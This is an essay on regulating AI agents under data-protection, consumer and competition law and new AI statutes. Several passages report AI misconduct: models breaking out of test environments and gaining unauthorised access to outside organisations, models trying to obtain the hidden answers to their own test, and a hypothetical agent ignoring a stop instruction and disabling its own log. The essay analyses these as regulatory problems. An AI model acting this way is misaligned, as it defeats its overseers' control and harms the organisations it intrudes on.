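American states have mostly used offices they already had. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reports of serious safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue companies that break the law. Large developers must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This partly covers internal use, the stage at which the Hugging Face breach began. But the office doesn't specialise in AI, and it may receive the summaries without checking them.

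New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is a compromise that sets up a new office inside an existing regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will receive developers' reports, and the attorney general will bring court cases. The office can hire AI specialists without having to build its own payroll and legal departments. A similar law in Illinois also requires large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028, so the state won't have to employ all the experts itself.

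Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the laws in California and New York apply their strictest duties based on the developer's size. This avoids difficult arguments about which systems are high-risk, but a small company with a very capable agent may escape those duties.

Two bills in Congress would create new federal bodies. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A company that left one violation uncorrected for a year could owe about $91 million. That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further, proposing to ban superintelligent AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Neither bill has become law. The draft AI AGENT Act would rely on the FTC instead.

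Britain has debated a new AI regulator for years without creating one. Ritchie and colleagues note that in its 2021 AI strategy, the government admitted that separate regulators might contradict one another and promised to consider whether more rules should apply across sectors. The 2023 white paper ruled out a new body, and Labour has not produced the law it promised on the most powerful models. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. Business Quarter reported in December that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had since indicated that international principles should come first.

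Ritchie and colleagues propose leaving most uses of AI to existing regulators and creating a new regulator to oversee only the most advanced AI development. The evidence supports this approach better than either a single AI agency or no new body. Britain could build on its existing AI Security Institute, though the institute would need legal powers to act as a regulator.

### Which jobs need a new body?

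| Job | What is missing | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the most capable models before release | Specialists, computers and clear legal access | A specialised body |
| Collecting incident reports from many companies | One recipient with the skill to compare them | A specialised office, possibly inside an existing regulator |
| Checking refund, lettings and shopping agents | Staff time and technical help | Money |
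| Sharing evidence between regulators | A clear legal basis | A change in the law |
| Choosing who leads when mandates overlap | A rule that binds the regulators | A change in the law |

The case for a specialised body is clearest for testing the most capable models. The work is expensive and the same for every country and sector, so it makes little sense for 27 data protection authorities to repeat it. If a model tends not to follow its instructions, that matters to a bank, a shop and a lettings company. One team could test the model and give the results to every regulator that needs them.

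Incident reports should also go to one office. Suppose a flaw in one model causes three unwanted purchases in Spain, a data leak in Ireland and a failed payment in Germany. Each authority might treat its own case as a minor fault, while an office that received all the reports could see that they had the same cause. New York's arrangement shows that this office doesn't have to be a separate agency.

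Ordinary uses of agents are different. Whether Gareth's provider misled him depends on what it promised, what it hid and what a reasonable customer would expect. The CMA routinely answers questions like these. If it needs a technician to test the agent, it should borrow one. Moving the case to an AI agency would separate the technician from the people who know consumer law, and the agency would have to send the case back if the problem turned out to be a hidden commission rather than a technical fault.

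A new agency wouldn't remove the need for coordination either. Unless legislators also transferred enforcement of data protection, consumer and competition law to it, the retailer with four regulators would have five. If they did, the agency would have to rebuild expertise that the older authorities took decades to acquire, and someone would still have to divide cases between it and the regulators that handle the same complaints when no AI is involved.

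The specialised body should therefore be small and technical, with a legal duty to help the other regulators. The AI Office partly fits, but it also has to enforce the rules on models and supervise many finished agents, which could easily take up all its staff. A government with limited money would do better to fund the shared testing first, because existing regulators could use the results at once under laws they already enforce.

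## How far do the old mandates reach as agents become more capable?

Data protection, consumer and competition law apply to a very capable agent just as they do to a simple one, if the harm involves personal data, a consumer or a market. But a capable agent can cause harm that involves none of these, for example by breaking into a company's computers during a test. In December 2026 the European Commission was reportedly preparing formal proceedings over such incidents under the AI Act rather than the older laws.

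### Which harm falls under which mandate?

| Harm | Old mandate | What triggers it | Before or after the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking private data | Data protection | The data relate to an identifiable person | Security duties apply before; orders and fines usually come after |
| Misleading a consumer | Consumer | A trader's conduct is likely to change the average consumer's decision | Usually after, though nobody needs to have lost money yet |
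| Shutting out rivals | Competition | A dominant company excludes them, or competitors agree to | After the exclusion starts, but sometimes before rivals close |
| A cyberattack run by an agent | Data protection, mainly against the organisation attacked | The attacker reaches personal data | Security duties apply before; the breach report comes after |
| Harm from many agents interacting | Competition, sometimes | The agents' owners agree or exchange confidential plans | After |
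| An agent acting against its developer's intent | Whichever one covers the result | The result affects personal data, a consumer or a market | Usually after |
| Agents used only inside a laboratory | Usually none | The agents handle personal data, or the harm spreads outside | Usually after, if at all |

Of the old laws, the GDPR gives regulators the most power to act before anything goes wrong. If the lettings company's impact assessment shows a high risk that the company can't reduce, it must consult the AEPD before it starts processing. The authority has up to eight weeks to give advice, or fourteen in a complex case, and can forbid the processing. This is the closest the old laws come to requiring approval before launch. But the duty to consult depends on the company's own assessment, so a company that considers its safeguards good enough doesn't have to consult the authority.

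Regulators rarely have to prove intent, so a company remains responsible even when its agent ignores instructions. This will help regulators more as agents become more independent, because companies will more often be able to say truthfully that they didn't intend what happened.

The weakness of the old laws is that they apply to an agent's effects, and disobedience may have none at first. Suppose Gareth's shopping agent ignores an instruction to stop, tries to switch off its own log, and then buys the right washing machine at the lowest price. A consumer authority would find a satisfied customer and probably no breach, even though an engineer would treat the agent's behaviour as a serious warning.

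### Harm without personal data, a consumer or a market

Suppose 20,000 people ask their agents to book a driving test. Each agent reserves three slots, in case a better one turns up, and cancels two the day before. Each has done roughly what its user wanted, but together they have made 60,000 reservations, and learners without an agent can't find a slot for months. The personal data are accurate, no trader has deceived anyone, and no company has lost business to a dominant rival.

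The body that runs the tests could fix this problem by limiting each person to one reservation. Financial regulators could step in if thousands of agents moved their users' savings out of one bank on the same afternoon. But those bodies have to notice that agents are the cause, and each sees only its own sector. None of the three mandates covers the interaction itself, except where it involves coordination between competitors.

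Cyberattacks expose a different gap. The GDPR covered the Spanish breach only because the attacker's agent reached personal data. If the agent had stolen only engineering drawings, the AEPD would have had no case. The police might have had one, but they would have needed to find the attacker.

Agents inside a laboratory are the hardest for the old mandates to reach. A developer can use them for months to write code, run experiments and help build the next model before selling anything. Data protection law covers any personal data the agents use, but not whether the developer can still control them.

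Outsiders mostly depend on the laboratories' consent to learn how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this effect on the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers advance faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the finding as a possible doubling of the pace of progress at Anthropic. Such a speed-up could affect everyone who later uses or competes with Anthropic's models, but it gives a consumer authority nothing to investigate.

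### When there is no company to hold responsible

The old laws assign duties to people or organisations. A commercial agent nearly always has a provider, a deployer or both. With an open model, anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and run an agent on rented servers. The developer may not know about the agent and cannot switch it off. Ordering the developer to withdraw the model would stop new downloads from the official page but not the use of existing copies.

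The person running the agent is still responsible but may be hard to find, and the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal use. A regulator might do better to approach the company that rents out the servers, although that company may be in another country and know little about what its customers do.

The GDPR applies to companies abroad that offer services to people in the EU, and the AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative there. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that a developer can be fined just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation. But it is hard to make a company comply if it has no staff, assets or plans in Europe, as the Garante found with DeepSeek.

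Even a company with many European customers can delay giving regulators access to its models. The EU asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. The Commission could do little except ask, because it did not yet have its enforcement powers over models.

### Fines for harm that nobody can undo

A fine can make a company more careful next time, but it can't retrieve a medical record that thousands of people have copied. It also deters only companies that can pay, and the sellers of Air AI mostly couldn't. As capable agents become cheaper, a company with five employees could do as much damage as a large one. A penalty of 4% of turnover, or even the GDPR's fixed maximum of €20 million, would have little effect once that company was bankrupt.

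Orders matter more than fines here, if they come early. Italy's action against ChatGPT and the WhatsApp order both changed a company's conduct before the authority had finished its case. But in both cases the product was already public and the authority could see what was wrong with it. If an agent does its damage in one night, an order will come too late to prevent it, because the authority will learn of the damage only afterwards.

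### How much can agents change during one case?

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the length of the software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and count a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. By this measure, public models reached about 27 hours in November 2026.

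If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it would double about 4.2 times within the new 15-month deadline for a draft decision in a cross-border GDPR case, making the tasks about 18 times longer. With the 12-month extension, it would double 7.5 times, making them about 180 times longer.

| Procedure | Months | Growth in task length at the current pace |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's ChatGPT order, until the service returned | 1 | 1.2 times |
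| The WhatsApp case, until the interim order | 6 | 3 times |
| GDPR draft decision, normal deadline | 15 | 18 times |
| GDPR draft decision, extended deadline | 27 | About 180 times |
| TikTok's transfers to China, until the draft | 41 | About 2,700 times |

If the pace continued, an authority might open a case about an agent that can do 27 hours of a person's work, and agents would be able to do about twelve weeks of work by the time it wrote its draft. If the authority used the extension, they would be able to do about two and a half years of work by then.

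That condition is very uncertain. The method is simple, but small errors in the doubling time compound. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Even a 10% change would turn the factor of 18 into anything from 14 to 25, and the factor of 180 into anything from about 110 to 320. The current task lengths are less certain than the trend, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

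The measure also mostly covers software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models do less well on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Naam (2026) objects more strongly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared extrapolated task lengths with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, this time requiring success in 80% of attempts. The extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. The gap isn't surprising, because real work involves unclear instructions and colleagues who change their minds. But it means that a lettings or refund agent may improve far less than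 18-fold in 15 months.

Longer tasks don't necessarily lead to greater harm, either. Gareth's agent doesn't need to be very capable to pick the shop that pays more commission, and a ruling against that practice would apply equally to its successor. Evidence about a particular system does go out of date, as does any remedy that depends on the system's design. An order not to train on private messages would make sense however capable the agent became, but an order to "ask the user before each booking" may not suit an agent that makes 300 bookings overnight for a travel company.

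The GDPR may still be useful in 2028, but the comparison shows that authorities need to take interim measures while a case is open and should write orders that specify the results they require.

### The reported EU proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic

The proceedings would concern OpenAI's Hugging Face breach and a similar incident at Anthropic, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Commission officials were in talks with both companies by 31 July 2026, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

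The old mandates fit these incidents badly. OpenAI's models tried to obtain the hidden answers to their own test, which aren't personal data. The direct victims were organisations, not consumers, and nobody has suggested that either company was trying to weaken a competitor. Although injury to consumers is hard to show, the US FTC is investigating both companies under its consumer mandate, as Constantin (2026) reports in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*.

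In Europe, the European Commission enforces the AI Act through its AI Office. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. No data protection, consumer or competition statute names either risk.

Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews. On 9 October, the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models escaping control. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the panel that the Office's first requests covered, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models can't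 break out of.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced proceedings or found a breach.

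The companies have at least two arguments. They could invoke the AI Act's exemption for research, although Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still amount to a failure to assess risks. This argument may depend largely on whether the models were already on sale, since it would be odd if a developer's duties for a product lapsed whenever it tested that product again. The companies could also point out that the incidents happened before 2 August, when the power to impose fines began, although the duties on developers had applied for a year by then.

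The European Commission's powers to investigate go well beyond those of most older regulators. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, with as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what officials looked at. If there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage, it can also order urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market.

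Keeping a model off the market is an odd remedy for something that went wrong in a laboratory, because the developer could keep testing the model there. The regulation lists this remedy only as an example, so the Commission could try a different order, such as requiring tests to run without an internet connection. A court would then have to decide whether the research exemption allows such an order.

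### Can competing laboratories agree to slow down?

Competition law can also limit what companies do to make agents safer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. OpenAI then revealed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026).

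The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. They are unlikely to get into trouble for telling one another about a security flaw if they leave out prices and product plans. A shared safety test carries somewhat more risk, because the largest developers could design it so that newcomers fail. An agreement to delay new models carries the most. If three developers each planned to release a better agent in March and all agreed to wait until September, their customers would go without it for six months. An agreement between competitors to limit what they sell is the kind of thing competition law exists to prevent, even if their reasons are good.

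In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. EU law, as written, is a little more flexible. It permits a restrictive agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves some competition. It is unclear whether avoiding a disaster would count as such a benefit, and companies must judge this themselves before they sign an agreement.

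In September, enforcers gave little encouragement to companies seeking antitrust exemptions so that they could agree on limits to AI development. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought these exemptions while asking for safety regulation, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The EU's top antitrust enforcer also voiced concern about the need to regulate AI companies, and argued that competition between them reduces risk. A senior US official was more open and said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

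The companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. By October the Trump administration was calling this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, because a few developers hold most of the market for agents and a slowdown on their terms could protect them from cheaper rivals. The safety concern may still be real, since a company can worry about both its models and its competitors.

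AI laboratories may not need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from competition experts. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One expert objected that competition agencies lack both the mandate and the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks laboratories already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

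Guidance from competition regulators would probably be enough for developers to share incident reports and tests. It's less suited to an agreement to cap capability, because an official whose mandate is to protect prices and choice would be deciding how powerful AI should be. Legislators could set the cap by law instead. Companies that obey a law haven't made an agreement with each other, and the law would also bind developers that refused to sign one.

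### What later laws can take from the old ones

Defenders of the old mandates can accept most of these limits and still argue that the old laws prepare the way for new ones. Spain has a record of an attack carried out by an agent because of the GDPR's breach rules. Companies that expect a consumer case have a reason to keep logs of what their agents bought and who authorised it, and investigators enforcing a future statute will need the same logs. Courts have also begun to settle basic questions that a new law would otherwise leave open, such as whether a company can deny responsibility for its chatbot.

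The AI Act's procedures look much like those of competition law. Interim measures based on an apparent breach, commitments that the Commission makes binding, and the accused company's access to the file all have close counterparts in competition cases like the one against Meta. As worded, the AI Act's test for interim measures is slightly easier to satisfy, because it requires a risk of serious damage, while the competition test requires a risk of damage that is both serious and irreparable. Commission officials therefore don't have to invent a way of running these cases, and judges will recognise the arguments.

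The old laws probably also shape companies' habits, though this is harder to measure. A company that has carried out impact assessments since 2018 has someone whose job is to ask what could go wrong before a launch, although in a badly run company that person fills in a form after the engineers have decided everything. Legislators may also treat old laws as a reason to delay new ones, as British governments have done with their promised AI bill.

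The old mandates also produce records only about the activities they cover. They have generated thousands of breach reports and complaints about products people use, but almost nothing about agents used only inside a laboratory. To learn about those agents, outsiders depend on the AI Act's powers of access, state laws such as California's, and what a company chooses not to redact.
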